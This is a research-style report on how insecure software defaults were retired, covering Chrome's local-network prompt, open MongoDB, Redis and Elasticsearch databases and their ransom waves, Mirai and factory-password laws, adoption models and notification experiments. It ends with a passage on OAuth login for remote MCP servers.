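Websites could check whether they already have permission and, if they don't, explain the prompt before it appears. None of the 45,000 did so. Van Ieperen worries that people who see too many unexplained prompts will start accepting all of them and be little safer than before.

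He also found that the restriction is weaker when the same company controls both the website and an app on the device. The company needs to pass only a few bytes to identify someone, and the website can make some contact with the device before Chrome shows the prompt. One Chinese app store sent requests that could have identified users this way, though he could not establish what they were for. Van Ieperen recommends that Chrome ask earlier in the connection, but he opposes asking before any contact because users would then see prompts even when nothing on their machine was listening.

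Another gap is that neither Chrome nor Firefox restricts links and redirects that open a local address as a full page, partly because many desktop programs use them to complete a login. Maya said that an early Firefox test version did restrict them and broke Google logins. Van Ieperen considers the permission effective against traditional DNS rebinding, but mentions a newer variant that uses this gap and opens a new window, which the user may notice.

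### Did the second design ship because it left devices alone?

Google says it could not wait for the makers and owners of local devices to update them. The history of the first design mostly supports this explanation. The HTTPS rule mainly required changes to websites, and Google put it into effect ten months after asking for feedback, though with exemptions. Device approval, which depended on updates to the devices, never took effect.

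There is fairly good evidence that the devices were a serious obstacle, although mixed content is a rival explanation because it was the obstacle websites complained about. Google suspended device approval before Chrome 130, even though websites had been able to get around the mixed content obstacle with the user's permission since Chrome 124. It then dropped the approval requirement, kept the prompt and the HTTPS rule, and released the result less than eight months after announcing the prototype. However, Google never published the compatibility problems behind the suspension.

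Websites were also harder to update than Chao suggested. Google repeatedly extended their exemptions under the first design and did so again under the second, and companies helped delay the WebSocket step. The second attempt also benefited from the first, which had given developers more than four years of warnings and produced much of the mixed-content solution.

The new design also works with devices that are never updated. Under Private Network Access, an old printer that could not give approval would have stopped working with an HTTPS website, and its owner could have done little about it. Under Local Network Access, the owner can keep using the printer with that website by clicking "Allow". Google could therefore change the default before most of the installed base was ready, which Mozilla had not been able to do with the Lax cookie default. But users now have to decide which websites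 to trust with their devices.

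## Open databases and default passwords: attack waves and laws

Chrome can shield an old printer from malicious websites because their requests pass through the browser, but it can't protect a database or camera that strangers reach directly over the internet. In the 2010s, many databases accepted such connections without a login, and many cameras and routers came with a password that anyone could look up. Mirai took over hundreds of thousands of these cameras and routers in 2016, and in January 2017 attackers wiped tens of thousands of databases. Database makers took between a few months and several years to change their defaults. California and the United Kingdom banned shared factory passwords, but only for products sold after the laws took effect.

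### Two settings that left databases open

A database is open to strangers if it listens on a public network address and doesn't ask for a login, so a safe default for either setting is enough to close it. Older databases such as MySQL and PostgreSQL had fairly secure defaults for both, according to Shodan's *It's the Data, Stupid!*, a post from July 2015. MongoDB, Redis and Elasticsearch, three newer databases popular with web developers, originally had neither. Their makers fixed different settings:

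| Database | Network default | Login default |
|---|---|---|
| MongoDB | Localhost only, in official Linux packages since version 2.6 (2014) and in every copy since 3.6 (late 2017) | Off |
| Redis | Since version 3.2 (2016), a server with no password and no chosen address refuses outside callers | Off |
| Elasticsearch | Localhost only since version 2.0 (2015) | On since version 8.0 (February 2022) |

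A user, Roman Shtylman, reported the problem with MongoDB's open network default in February 2012. The first fix came about two years later, in version 2.6. According to MongoDB's release notes, that version listened only on localhost if the operator installed it from the company's packages for the main Linux families. Servers installed any other way still listened everywhere. MongoDB also kept updating the older 2.4 line, which had the open default as late as April 2015. Version 3.6 changed the default for everyone, nearly six years after the report, but still left logins off by default. One user complained to MongoDB that the 3.6 notes told operators how to lift the localhost limit without first warning them to set up passwords.

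Redis changed much faster. Its creator, Salvatore Sanfilippo, had designed it for trusted networks, and in a late 2015 post under the name antirez he called it "totally insecure if exposed to the outside world". He also showed how an outsider could take over the machine running an open Redis server. Reports of break-ins rose within weeks. Haber (2015) wrote in *3 Critical Points about Security*, a post on the Redis company's blog, that Sanfilippo's demonstration had probably prompted them, although the weakness was much older.

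Sanfilippo responded with protected mode, which reached users in 2016. It takes effect only if the operator has set neither a password nor a network address, so it doesn't affect servers configured deliberately. Redis calls it a compromise, because many operators need to reach the database from another machine and would override a simple localhost default.

Elasticsearch users needed a paid Gold subscription for encryption, user accounts and access rules until May 2019, when Elastic, the company behind the database, made these features free. Before then, users of the free version could put a firewall or a password-checking proxy in front of the database, but they had no built-in login to turn on. The free features stayed off by default for another 33 months, until version 8.0. Elastic's *Getting started with security enabled by default in three easy steps* (2021) explained the change by describing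 a common pattern in which developers build a prototype with sample data, don't think about security because it is only on the local network, and later put the prototype into production.

### From the 2017 ransom wave to routine attacks

Wiping an open database takes little skill, because a program can scan for servers, connect, delete the data and leave a note demanding Bitcoin for its return. KrebsOnSecurity (2017) reported that attackers had erased at least 29,000 MongoDB databases this way by 10 January 2017. Rival groups replaced each other's notes, so victims couldn't tell who had their data, and hardly anyone who paid got it back. *Hands Off my Database* (2019) traced 160 payments in the MongoDB attacks, worth about 26 bitcoins, and lists MySQL, Elasticsearch, Cassandra, Hadoop and CouchDB among the later targets.

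Another wave hit MongoDB later in 2017. According to Trend Micro's *Hacking Groups Attack More than 20 Thousand MongoDB Databases*, one group alone compromised 22,000 servers. In July 2020, the "Meow" attacks destroyed thousands of open databases, mostly Elasticsearch and MongoDB, without demanding a ransom.

The attacks have since become routine. Van Liebergen, Gomez and colleagues (2025), in *All your (data)base are belong to us*, studied ransom notes from 60,427 servers running Elasticsearch, MySQL or MariaDB between May 2021 and April 2024, and attributed 76% of the infections to one group. In March 2024, more than 6,000 servers were newly infected, 60% more than a year earlier.

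The researchers also put five MySQL servers online as bait, with an empty administrator password. Attackers wiped them after 14 hours on average. None of the attackers copied more than the first ten rows of each table, so they could not have returned the data to a victim who paid.

### Open servers before and after the changes

Several counts of open MongoDB servers exist, though nobody repeated the same survey throughout:

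| Date | Open MongoDB servers | Situation at the time |
|---|---|---|
| February 2015 | About 40,000 | Official Linux packages had the safer network default |
| July 2015 | Nearly 30,000 | The same |
| December 2015 | At least 35,000 | The same |
| January 2017 | More than 52,000 | The first ransom wave was under way |
| January 2026 | 3,100 | Every new copy had had the safer default for eight years |

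The first figure comes from Softpedia's *Memcached and Redis servers are in the same situation* (2015) and the next two from Shodan. KrebsOnSecurity took the 2017 figure from a Shodan search and described the servers only as publicly accessible, so the figure may include some that required a login. The last figure comes from *MongoDB Ransom Isn’t Back* (Morag, 2026), a report from the security company Flare.

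Even measured from December 2015, the number of open servers fell by about 91% in ten years. If the decline was steady, the number halved roughly every three years. Morag found more than 200,000 MongoDB servers visible on the internet, so about 1.5% were open, far below the 10% line. The counts don't show when the share fell below 10%, or whether most of the decline came soon after the attacks.

Attackers had already wiped 1,416 of the 3,100 open servers. Paubox's *Study finds 46% of exposed databases were already compromised* summarizes a study with a very different result, in which 3,525 of 3,532 exposed MongoDB servers contained a ransom note. That study collected its cases from 2021 to 2026 and may have been more likely to include servers that attackers had already found. Both results suggest that attackers are now likely to find an open database.

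Redis shows the effect of a default more directly. Rapid7's *NICER Protocol Deep Dive* (2020) reports a scan of 102,801 Redis servers on the internet. About 75% required a login. Another 13%, or 13,590 servers, revealed their version number, which suggests that they were open. Protected mode blocked the scanner on 9,255 more. These servers had no password and would presumably have answered if Sanfilippo had not changed the default, so protected mode seems to have closed about two in five of the servers that would otherwise have been open.

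The effect may be larger, since some operators probably set a password after protected mode blocked them. Trend Micro's *More Than 8,000 Unsecured Redis Instances Found in the Cloud* gives a lower count of open servers for the same year. About four years after the default change, the insecure share was just above or just below 10%, depending on which count is used.

### Old versions and new installations

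Old software accounted for only some of the open MongoDB servers in the first months after the default changed. Shodan's *It's Still the Data, Stupid!*, a count from December 2015, found 7,038 open servers running three releases of the old 2.4 line. But the most common single version, with 3,010 servers, was 3.0.7, which came out after the change.

Shodan concluded that many people were changing the new default to something less secure, or upgrading the program while keeping an old configuration file. Both probably happened, but some of those 3,010 operators may have changed nothing, because MongoDB's first fix covered only the official Linux packages. Anyone who installed version 3.0 another way still got the open default.

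A new installation can also contain old software. Shodan noticed that most open MongoDB servers ran in commercial clouds and suspected that cloud companies rarely updated their ready-made machine images. A customer who started a new machine could therefore get a default that MongoDB had already abandoned.

Ready-made images can also undo a current default. Over three months, Morag found 763 container images on Docker Hub, a public library of packaged software, that set MongoDB to listen on all interfaces without requiring a login. Most looked like personal experiments, but users had downloaded two more than 15,000 times each. Such an image is safe until someone also opens the container's port to the internet, which Morag says is common.

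For Elasticsearch, van Liebergen and colleagues blame the slow adoption of version 8.0. They found that 89% of the infected servers ran an older version. This figure somewhat overstates the role of old software, because the data begin about nine months before version 8.0 was released. On the remaining 11%, someone had presumably weakened the default, for example by choosing an easy password.

Their estimate of adoption is weaker. In 2024 they took a sample of about 6,000 Elasticsearch servers from Shodan. Only about 1,000 showed a usable version number, and 7.6% of those ran 8.x. Scans reveal very little about servers that require a login, so the sample probably missed many servers running 8.x, and actual adoption may have been well above 7.6%.

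MySQL shows how little an optional tool can do for the operators who need it most. Since December 2010, MySQL has included a script that sets strong passwords for the default accounts, but operators have to run it themselves. About 98% of the infected MySQL servers ran a version that included the script. MySQL servers were still much less likely to be infected than Elasticsearch servers. Elasticsearch accounted for two-thirds of the infections, although only roughly 50,000 servers running it were online in June 2024, compared with millions running MySQL.

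### How Mirai used factory passwords

Mirai broke into cameras, video recorders and routers in roughly the same way the ransom groups broke into databases, except that it needed a password. It searched the internet for devices that accepted Telnet, an old method of typing commands on a remote machine. It then tried about 60 common factory username and password pairs on each device it found. If a pair worked, the attackers installed Mirai on the device, which then joined the search.

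The attackers used the captured devices to flood servers with traffic. In October 2016 an attack on Dyn, a company that ran DNS for many large websites, made Twitter and Netflix hard to reach. Mirai compromised hundreds of thousands of devices, including broadband routers from some of the UK's largest internet providers, according to Broadband Deals' *Simple passwords are now outlawed in the UK*.

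Owners of infected cameras had less reason to act than the operators of wiped databases, because a camera that was attacking Dyn could still work normally for its owner. Restarting the camera removed Mirai, but the password stayed the same, so another infected device could soon reinfect it. On some models the owner could not change the Telnet password, because the manufacturer had built it into the software. Only the manufacturer could have prevented those infections, and the damage mostly fell on companies that had no contract with the manufacturer or the owner. This makes the case for regulation stronger than it was for the database attacks, where the operator who left the server open was usually the one who lost data.

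### California and the United Kingdom

California passed its law two years after Mirai. The UK first tried a voluntary code of practice in 2018, then legislated because of concerns that too few manufacturers were following it, according to Taylor Wessing's *The UK's Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure Bill*.

| | California | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2020 | 29 April 2024 |
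| Password rule | A different password for each device, or a new login that the user must create before first access | A different password for each product, or one that the user defines |
| Products | Devices that can connect to the internet and have an IP or Bluetooth address | Connectable consumer products, with exceptions |
| Enforcement | The Attorney General and local government lawyers | The Office for Product Safety and Standards (OPSS) |
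| Maximum penalty | None specified in the law | £10 million or 4% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, plus £20,000 for each further day |

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 327* (2018) requires "reasonable" security features that suit the device and the information it handles. It is often described as a ban on default passwords, but its password rule is only one way to meet this requirement, for devices that people can log in to from outside the local network. A manufacturer that ships every camera with the same password could in theory argue that its other protections are reasonable, though that argument would be hard to defend after Mirai.

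The law covers devices sold or offered for sale in California. It exempts devices subject to federal security requirements and certain activities under medical privacy law. Individuals can't sue under it. FKKS's *California Passes New Connected Device Cybersecurity Law* notes that the text names no specific penalties. An amendment in force since January 2023 lets manufacturers comply through a security label instead. That route must include a test, inspection or certification by a third party, according to the current text in FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*.

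The UK rules are stricter and more precise. The *Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure (Security Requirements for Relevant Connectable Products) Regulations* (2023) bar manufacturers from basing unique passwords on public information or a simple sequence such as "password1" and "password2". Manufacturers may base a password on the serial number only if they use a sound cryptographic method to scramble it. The rule applies once a product has left its factory state, so a shared password for the initial setup seems to be allowed if the user must replace it. It does not cover cryptographic keys, API keys, or PINs for pairing devices over Bluetooth and similar connections.

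Manufacturers must also publish a contact for reporting security flaws and the minimum period during which they will provide updates, but the rules don't set a length for that period. Some critics quoted in ITPro's *Everything you need to know about the Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure* objected that only three of 13 recommendations had become law. Exempt products include desktop and laptop computers, tablets without a cellular connection, medical devices, smart meters, electric car chargers and, after an amendment, motor vehicles. Computers and tablets designed only for children under 14 are still covered.

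The fines in the table come from the *Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure Act 2022* (2022). OPSS can also order a company to fix a problem, stop selling a product or recall it, according to OPSS's *Consumer connectable product security regulations* (2024). OPSS may order a recall only if its lesser powers would not be enough.

### What nobody has measured

No study seems to have isolated the effect of either law on devices on sale or connected to the internet, and there is no prominent example of a fine under either password rule. That could be because manufacturers comply, regulators settle problems quietly, or nobody checks very often. OPSS publishes the formal notices it serves, but counting them would reveal little about products it never examined.

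A useful study would buy the same device models before and after a law took effect and test how each one handles its first login. Comparing places with and without the law would be harder, because a manufacturer that changes its software for California may find it cheaper to sell the same version everywhere. Devices in Texas would then improve too, and the law would appear to have had no effect. Some manufacturers had also begun to print a different password on each router before either law, so a study that covered only the years afterwards could wrongly attribute that change to the law.

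The UK government must publish its first review of the regulations by late April 2029. That will be more than twelve years after Mirai.

### Harm changed defaults more reliably than habits

Redis is the clearest case of public harm changing a vendor's default. Attackers broke into Redis servers after Sanfilippo's post, and Redis added protected mode within months of the break-ins. Sanfilippo could make that decision alone, and the change left most deliberate setups working. Elastic also gave accidental exposure as its reason for changing the default, but version 8.0 came five years after the first ransom attacks on Elasticsearch. For more than two of those years, Elastic still sold the login feature as part of a paid product. This gave it a commercial reason to wait, though Elastic has not said that this caused the delay.

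The effect of attacks is harder to judge for MongoDB. It narrowed the default in 2014, before any large attack, so attacks can't explain that step. They may have hastened the rest of the change, which MongoDB completed in the same year as the ransom waves.

The effect on operators looks weaker, and publicity alone did little. KrebsOnSecurity wrote that researchers were announcing another huge open MongoDB database almost every week before the attacks, yet the number of open servers had grown since 2015. An attack gets the attention of the operator who loses data, but new operators keep making the same mistake. In 2024, seven years after the first wave, attackers were still finding thousands of new victims a month. The large fall in open MongoDB servers could reflect better habits, the safer default, cloud firewalls or owners abandoning wiped servers, and the available counts can't separate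 these causes.

Both password laws cover only physical devices and the software that goes with them, so neither would have helped the database operators. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, most of which applies from December 2027, will also require secure defaults in much commercial software.

A law on new products also leaves existing ones in use until their owners replace them. Suppose every router sold in the UK before April 2024 had a shared password, every later one complied, and households replaced their routers evenly over an eight-year cycle. The insecure share would fall by 12.5 percentage points a year and would not drop below 10% until the middle of 2031. Devices that people keep longer, such as cameras and video recorders, would take longer. A manufacturer could speed this up with an update that makes owners choose a new password, but neither law requires such an update for products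 sold before the law took effect.

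## Which levers moved the earlier defaults, and how fast

The UK's password rules take effect only as fast as households replace their routers. Replacement also set the pace of several other migrations away from insecure defaults. Surveys of machines that operators run themselves found that the number or share of insecure ones took about three years to halve. In surveys of web traffic, halving took about one year, partly because a few large websites account for much of that traffic. The decline usually began closer in time to a vendor's decision than to an incident or a law.

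### The migrations side by side

Web encryption has two columns below because HTTPS spread and TLS 1.0 declined for different reasons. The half-life is the time the insecure share takes to halve, assuming a steady rate of decline. For MongoDB, it is based on the number of open servers because the early counts don't include a share.

| | Cloud metadata (AWS) | Cookies (Chrome) | HTTPS (Chrome) | TLS 1.0 | Local devices (Chrome) | Open databases (MongoDB) |
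|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flaw publicly known | 2017 | 2006 | No clear date | 2011 | 1996 | 2012 |
| Secure option available | November 2019 | April 2016 | February 1995 | 2008, in main browsers 2013–14 | Mid-2025 | No clear date |
| Default change | In pieces from March 2023 | August 2020 | October 2026 | 2013–14 | October 2025 | 2014 in part, late 2017 in full |
| Removal | None | None | None | 2020–21, in browsers | None | None |
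| Insecure share below 10% | Not by 2025 | By March 2021 | About 2020 | By February 2018 | Not measured | By January 2026 |
| Measured decline | 93% to about 50% of machines, 2022–25 | 98% to about 4% of sites, 2020–21 | 55–70% to 1–5% of page loads, 2015–20 | Nearly 100% to 2.8% of connections, 2012–18 | Not measured | At least 35,000 to 3,100 servers, 2015–26 |
| Half-life | 3.4 years | Too abrupt to fit | About 1 year | About 1.2 years | Unknown | 2.9 years |
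| Closest lever | Vendor defaults that customers can override | Vendor mandate | Free certificates, later browser warnings | New browser versions | Vendor mandate | Vendor default, ransom attacks |
| Evidence for that lever | Moderate | Strong | Weak | Moderate | Strong, but effect unknown | Weak |
| Who paid | Customers with old programs to update | Websites that relied on cross-site cookies | Let's Encrypt, hosting companies, site owners | Server operators, owners of old devices | Websites, and users who answer prompts | Operators, some of whom lost data |

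The cookie figures come from two samples, 5,000 popular sites in 2020 and a much larger group in 2021. Shared factory passwords have no column because nobody has measured how many devices still use them.

Secure options took from about four months, for local devices, to more than 31 years, for HTTPS, to become the default, so an option's age is a poor guide to when that will happen. Insecure options are rarely removed. Browser makers removed TLS 1.0 only after its use had fallen below 10%, and Google likewise made HTTPS the default once unencrypted pages had become uncommon. For cookies, the default changed first, and that change produced most of the drop in insecure use.

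### How good the evidence is

The evidence is best for cookies because the same websites can be compared across browsers. They were far more exposed in Firefox or Safari than in Chrome, and the browser's default explains the difference. Google made the change for local devices, but nobody has measured how many harmful requests the prompt stops.

In the metadata case, one survey found a difference between new and old machines. This suggests that settings applied at launch made the difference, but it doesn't show whether they came from Amazon's defaults or its customers' own templates. For TLS 1.0, the timing fits the arrival of TLS 1.2 in browsers much better than it fits the card industry's deadline. MongoDB's new default, the ransom attacks and cloud firewalls overlapped, so their effects are hard to separate. Redis provides better evidence for the effect of a database default, since a scan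 found thousands of servers that only the new default was protecting.

The move to HTTPS had the most coinciding causes, and there is no sound way to divide the credit among them. Free certificates, hosting companies' automation, browser warnings and a small search advantage all arrived within a few years. Google also lobbied website owners directly. Emily Schechter's 2017 talk, *Inside "MOAR TLS"*, describes a Google project that looked for the main obstacles to HTTPS and worked through them one by one.

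### The bias toward famous cases

These migrations are well documented because each involved a large company or a well-known attack. Defaults that stayed insecure and drew little attention are harder to find, and leaving them out makes change look more likely than it is. Some of the famous cases also include easily forgotten failures, such as Google's first design for local devices and the attempts by Mozilla and Apple to make Lax the cookie default.

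Datadog's cloud surveys offer a partial correction because they also follow less famous settings, such as long-lived access keys. Datadog counts long-lived credentials among the most common causes of publicly documented cloud breaches, and safer short-lived ones are available. Repeated incidents and an available fix were evidently not enough to get old keys replaced. The share of AWS users with keys more than three years old rose from 20% in 2023 to 30% in 2026, and the equivalent figure on Google Cloud rose from about 17% to 29%.

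The same survey also tracks an optional upgrade that has spread quite well. Companies that use GitHub Actions, a service that builds and deploys software automatically, can give it a permanent AWS key or let it request short-lived credentials. The share using only short-lived credentials rose from 37% in 2024 to 54% in 2026. The share still using any permanent keys fell from 63% to 46%, a half-life of about 4.4 years. Datadog does not link this to a default change or a mandate, but says the newer method is easier to deploy. Some of the decline in the metadata case might likewise have happened without Amazon's new defaults.

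### A model of the decline

A simple model helps to separate new deployments from old ones. Let *N* be the number of deployments and *I* the number that are insecure, so the insecure share is *s* = *I*/*N*. Each year operators retire a fraction *r* of all deployments. They add enough new ones to replace these and to make the total grow at rate *g*, which comes to (*g* + *r*)*N*. A fraction *p* of the new deployments is insecure. Operators also repair a fraction *m* of the insecure ones without replacing them. The number of insecure deployments then changes as follows:

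*dI/dt* = *p*(*g* + *r*)*N* − (*r* + *m*)*I*

To get the share, divide by *N* and subtract *gs*, because the total is growing too:

*ds/dt* = (*g* + *r*)(*p* − *s*) − *ms*

The first term moves the share toward *p* as new deployments arrive, and the second represents repair. A default change only lowers *p*, so its effect on the installed base depends on how quickly operators replace existing deployments.

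As the number of systems grows, the insecure share can fall while the number of insecure systems rises. Suppose 500 of 1,000 servers are insecure and nobody repairs any. Over a year operators retire 100 servers, half of them insecure, and add 400, of which 80 are insecure. The insecure share falls from 50% to 41%, but the number of insecure servers rises to 530. That number falls only if retirement and repair remove insecure servers faster than new insecure ones appear, which happens when (*r* + *m*)*s* is greater than *p*(*g* + *r*).

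If the rates stay constant, the share eventually settles at

*s\** = *p*(*g* + *r*) / (*g* + *r* + *m*)

With no repair, this equals *p*. If a fifth of new deployments are insecure, waiting will never bring the insecure share below 20%. To reach 10%, operators would have to repair old deployments at the same rate as new ones arrive. If nobody repairs the old ones, more than 90% of new deployments have to keep the secure default for the share to fall below 10%.

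### Working through the metadata figures

If every new deployment is secure, *p* is zero and the insecure share shrinks at the constant rate *k* = *g* + *r* + *m*, with a half-life of ln 2 / *k*. In the metadata case *p* was well above zero, so the same calculation gives only a net rate that combines all the influences. The share fell from 93% in September 2022 to about 50% three years later, a net rate of ln(0.93/0.50)/3, or 0.21 a year, which implies a half-life of 3.4 years.

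| Period | Machines not enforcing version 2 | Net rate of decline per year |
|---|---|---|
| 2022–23 | 93% to 79% | 0.16 |
| 2023–24 | 79% to 68% | 0.15 |
| 2024–25 | 68% to about 50% | 0.31 |

The decline was about twice as fast in the last year. The 2025 figure is given only as "one in two", but even if the true share was 53%, the rate would have been 0.25. Changes in the sample are a bigger concern, because the 2022 survey covered just over 600 organizations, while Datadog (2023) drew on thousands for the 21% enforcement figure behind the second reading. Some of the first year's decline may therefore come from sampling different customers.

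The figures also suggest that operators rarely repaired old machines. Machines from the 2023 survey that were still running a year later were at least about a year old. If operators had been switching them to version 2, enforcement among them should have risen above 21%, but Datadog found it on only 10% of machines more than a year old. Differences between the samples may explain part of this, but careful operators probably also replace their machines more often. The model uses the same retirement rate for secure and insecure machines. If insecure machines last longer, the final part of the decline will be slower than the half-life implies.

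New machines probably became considerably safer, unless the sample changed again. In September 2024, 58% of machines launched in the previous two weeks did not enforce version 2. If that share, *p*, had stayed the same and nobody had fixed old machines, the overall share could not have fallen below 58%, yet a year later it was about 50%. Operators could instead have begun fixing old machines, but that seems less likely because Tafani-Dereeper reported that older machines were still lagging in 2025.

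The insecure share would reach 10% around the middle of 2033 at the average rate, or around the end of 2030 at the rate of the last year. Both dates depend on *p* continuing to fall. Amazon's account-level default can't bring *p* to zero because customers can override the default during or after a launch, as Datadog's *EC2 setting 'IMDS Defaults' should enforce IMDSv2 by default* explains.

Progress looks slower when counted by customer. According to Datadog, 95% of organizations using Amazon's virtual machines in 2022 had at least one that did not enforce version 2. Two years later, the figure was about 77%. An attacker targeting a particular company may need only one such machine.

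### Who benefits and who has to change

Transitions are easiest when the people who have to make a change also benefit from it. Thaler and Aboba (2008) drew this conclusion from case studies in *What Makes for a Successful Protocol?*, written for the Internet Architecture Board, a committee that advises on the Internet's technical development. They also found that a protocol is more likely to succeed if the first adopter benefits even when nobody else adopts it.

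Security made little difference to early success, since attackers often ignore a protocol until it is common. WEP, the original encryption for Wi-Fi, was poorly designed but spread widely because there was no alternative and each network could turn it on independently. Wi-Fi survived WEP's flaws because its standard left room for a replacement. Thaler and Aboba thought a protocol with security flaws was much more likely to fail if it left no room to replace the flawed part.

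Ozment and Schechter (2006), in *Bootstrapping the Adoption of Internet Security Protocols*, modelled the problem of getting started. In their model, a user adopts a security technology when its benefit exceeds its cost *c*, and the benefit grows with the fraction *x* of other users who have adopted it. In the version they preferred, the benefit is

*B*(*x*) = ln(1 + *Qx*), where *Q* = *e^M* − 1

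and *M* is the benefit once everyone has adopted. Setting *B*(*x*) equal to *c* gives the tipping point, beyond which adoption spreads without help:

*x\** = (*e^c* − 1) / (*e^M* − 1)

If *M* is 2 and *c* is 1, the tipping point is 27%. A subsidy that halves the cost lowers it to 10%. A mandate can also get a technology past the tipping point if it covers enough users.

The early history of HTTPS fits this model. Visa and Mastercard required online merchants to use it, but the mandate did not spread it to other websites. In 2006 there were fewer than 300,000 certificates, compared with 40 million registered names under .com alone. A certificate cost between $20 and almost $1,000. Let's Encrypt later offered free certificates, a subsidy in the model's terms, and HTTPS spread far beyond merchants.

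Authentication has an extra difficulty, because a program that accepts messages from senders who can't prove their identity gains little from checking the others, but refusing those messages cuts it off from everyone who has not upgraded. Trammell (2018), in *Optional Security Is Not An Option*, blamed the poor record of optional security partly on the base-rate fallacy, the mistake of ignoring how common something is. If 99% of honest senders do not sign their messages, nearly every unsigned message is genuine, and a warning about unsigned messages will almost always be a false alarm. As more senders adopt signatures, refusing unsigned messages blocks fewer honest senders. Similarly, Chrome could warn about HTTP without troubling most users once few public sites relied on it.

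Supporting old and new versions side by side for a long time avoids breaking things, but Thaler (2017), in *Planning for Protocol Adoption and Subsequent Transitions*, warned that people may keep deploying the old version during the overlap, which makes its eventual removal more painful. Attackers can also choose the weaker of the two. An abrupt switch is impractical when many independent parties are involved, so Thaler recommended dividing the transition into phases, each with a condition for moving to the next, such as a fixed date or a level of use below which the old version can be removed.

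The metadata case fits these theories poorly. A customer who required version 2 got the protection without waiting for anyone else, and on most machines would probably have broken nothing. Yet only 7% of machines enforced it after nearly three years. The adoption model is based on people noticing a choice and weighing it, but many operators may not have known about the setting or given it any thought.

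### What happens when operators receive a warning

If operators leave insecure settings in place mainly because they don't know about them, telling them should fix much of the problem. Zeng, Li and colleagues (2019) tested this with a randomized experiment in *Fixing HTTPS Misconfigurations at Scale*. They used data from Google's web crawler to find sites with faulty or outdated encryption, including almost 1.3 million that connected with an old TLS version. For each type of problem, they randomly selected groups of 1,000 sites to receive different versions of an email and a control group to receive none.

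Each email explained the problem and how to fix it. Google sent some through Search Console, a service that website owners sign up for. The University of California, Berkeley sent others to the contacts listed in public records for each domain. After 56 days, between 7% and 34% of the notified sites had fixed the problem, depending on its type. These rates differed from the control group's by less than ten percentage points.

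The researchers found no detectable effect from varying the emails' subject lines (general or specific), explanations (technical or about users' safety), or language (English or translated). Recipients opened about 60% of the emails from Google, so many owners read the warning and still did nothing. Some worried about locking out old software, and others may have depended on a hosting company to make the change.

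Notices had more effect when the danger was obvious. Zeng and colleagues compared their results with an earlier experiment on Heartbleed, in which the patching rate after eight days was 13 percentage points higher among notified operators than in the control group. In another experiment, 62% of notified owners of malware-infected websites cleaned them up, compared with 45% of those who weren't notified. Notices also have to reach the right person. In *Didn't You Hear Me?*, Stock, Pellegrino and colleagues contacted more than 24,000 domains to find out why earlier campaigns had left most systems unpatched. Wrong addresses, spam filters and distrust of the sender probably accounted for many of the failures.

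A second experiment by Zeng and colleagues had a very different outcome. Browser makers had decided to stop trusting certificates from Symantec, a security company, after finding serious problems in how it issued them. From April 2018, visitors to a site that still used one would see a full-page warning. The researchers notified 665 affected sites in March and left 50 as a control group. About 90% of all the sites replaced their certificates within 40 days, and the notices made no detectable difference.

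The deadline probably explains most of the gap between the two experiments, but the experiments don't prove it. Every site in the second experiment faced the same deadline, so there was no comparison group without one. Browser makers had also publicized the change widely, and a new certificate is easier to install than a new TLS version on an old server. With only 50 control sites, the researchers could have missed a modest effect of the notices.

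Ordinary certificate expiry supports the same interpretation. Between 85% and 90% of control sites with a certificate about to expire renewed it within two weeks, often automatically. An expiry date is a removal date that everyone knows in advance, and hosting companies have built their systems around it.

Some internet providers can apply pressure more directly by quarantining a vulnerable system, which means restricting its connection until the owner fixes it. Çetin, Gañán and colleagues studied this approach in *Tell Me You Fixed It* (2019) because ordinary notices had produced disappointing results.

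### When each lever worked

**Vendor mandates** worked when the vendor could enforce the new behaviour in its own product and people who needed the old behaviour could keep it. Chrome's cookie change met both conditions, since a website could keep its cross-site cookies by adding a label. The first design for local devices did not meet the second condition, because old devices could not grant approval. Google's planned ban on third-party cookies had a similar problem, and much of the burden would have fallen on Google's advertising competitors.

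A vendor that acts alone risks losing users, so Thaler recommends that an independent organization persuade competitors to move together, as the Internet Society did for the launch of IPv6, the newer system of internet addresses. Browser makers jointly announced the retirement of TLS 1.0. Mozilla and Apple had no such agreement when they tested the Lax cookie default, and they withdrew it when websites and apps broke.

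**Breaking changes** worked on deployments that would otherwise stop functioning, provided their operators had a replacement ready. Websites with Symantec certificates had both a replacement and a clear deadline. Many servers that accepted both old and new TLS versions kept accepting the old ones after browsers dropped them, because the change didn't affect those servers. A breaking change therefore raises the repair rate *m* for deployments that depend on the old behaviour, but may do little for those that merely allow it.

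**Incidents** worked best on vendors who could respond without asking anyone else. Redis changed its default within months of a wave of break-ins, and Amazon released its secure option soon after the Capital One breach. Operators responded quickly to Heartbleed because the patch did not lock out older software. Publicity had much less effect where the fix could break something or the harm fell on somebody else. New operators who did not live through the incident also arrive every year, so *p* stays high unless the default changes too.

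**Regulation** has the least evidence in its favour. The password laws can lower *p* for new products, but they don't cover old devices, and nobody has measured their effect. The UK competition authority's commitments helped keep third-party cookies in place, because the authority was concerned with competition. The card industry's rule was a private contract, but it shows what a law might need: a named party who has to comply, a duty that covers existing systems and a penalty that party can't easily ignore. Its effect is also unmeasured.

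## Remote MCP servers: why login is still optional

Login is still an optional safeguard for remote MCP servers, much as Amazon's session tokens were in 2019. The Model Context Protocol has had rules for login since March 2025, and its maintainers have revised them three times, most recently in July 2026, but no version requires a server to check who is calling. Survey estimates of the share of servers without a login range from 9% to 92%, largely because the surveys counted different things.

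### One connection through OAuth

Authentication establishes who is calling, and authorization determines what that caller may do. MCP's authorization rules cover both and build on OAuth. An authorization server logs the user in and issues access tokens. The company that runs the MCP server can also run the authorization server.

Suppose a user connects an AI application to `mcp.example.com`, a server that can read the user's stored files. Under the July 2026 rules of the Model Context Protocol, the connection proceeds as follows:

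1. The client sends a request without a token. The server refuses it with the status code 401 and gives the address of a metadata file. It should also name the permission the client needs, such as `files:read`.
2. The client downloads the file, which identifies the authorization server, and then downloads that server's own metadata. It records the authorization server's identifier, called the issuer.
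3. The client obtains an ID that the authorization server will accept. It can use one arranged in advance, register on the spot through Dynamic Client Registration, or give the web address of a file that describes it, called a Client ID Metadata Document.
4. The client generates a random secret and opens the authorization server's login page in the user's browser. The request includes a scrambled version of the secret and the address of the MCP server that the token is for.
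5. The user logs in and consents. The authorization server sends the browser to the client's callback address with a short-lived code. It should add its issuer in a field called `iss`, which the client compares with the one it recorded.
6. The client sends the code and the original secret to the authorization server and receives an access token. This use of a secret, known as PKCE, prevents someone who intercepts the code from exchanging it for a token.
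7. The client repeats its first request with the token. The MCP server checks that the token is valid and meant for it, then accepts the call.

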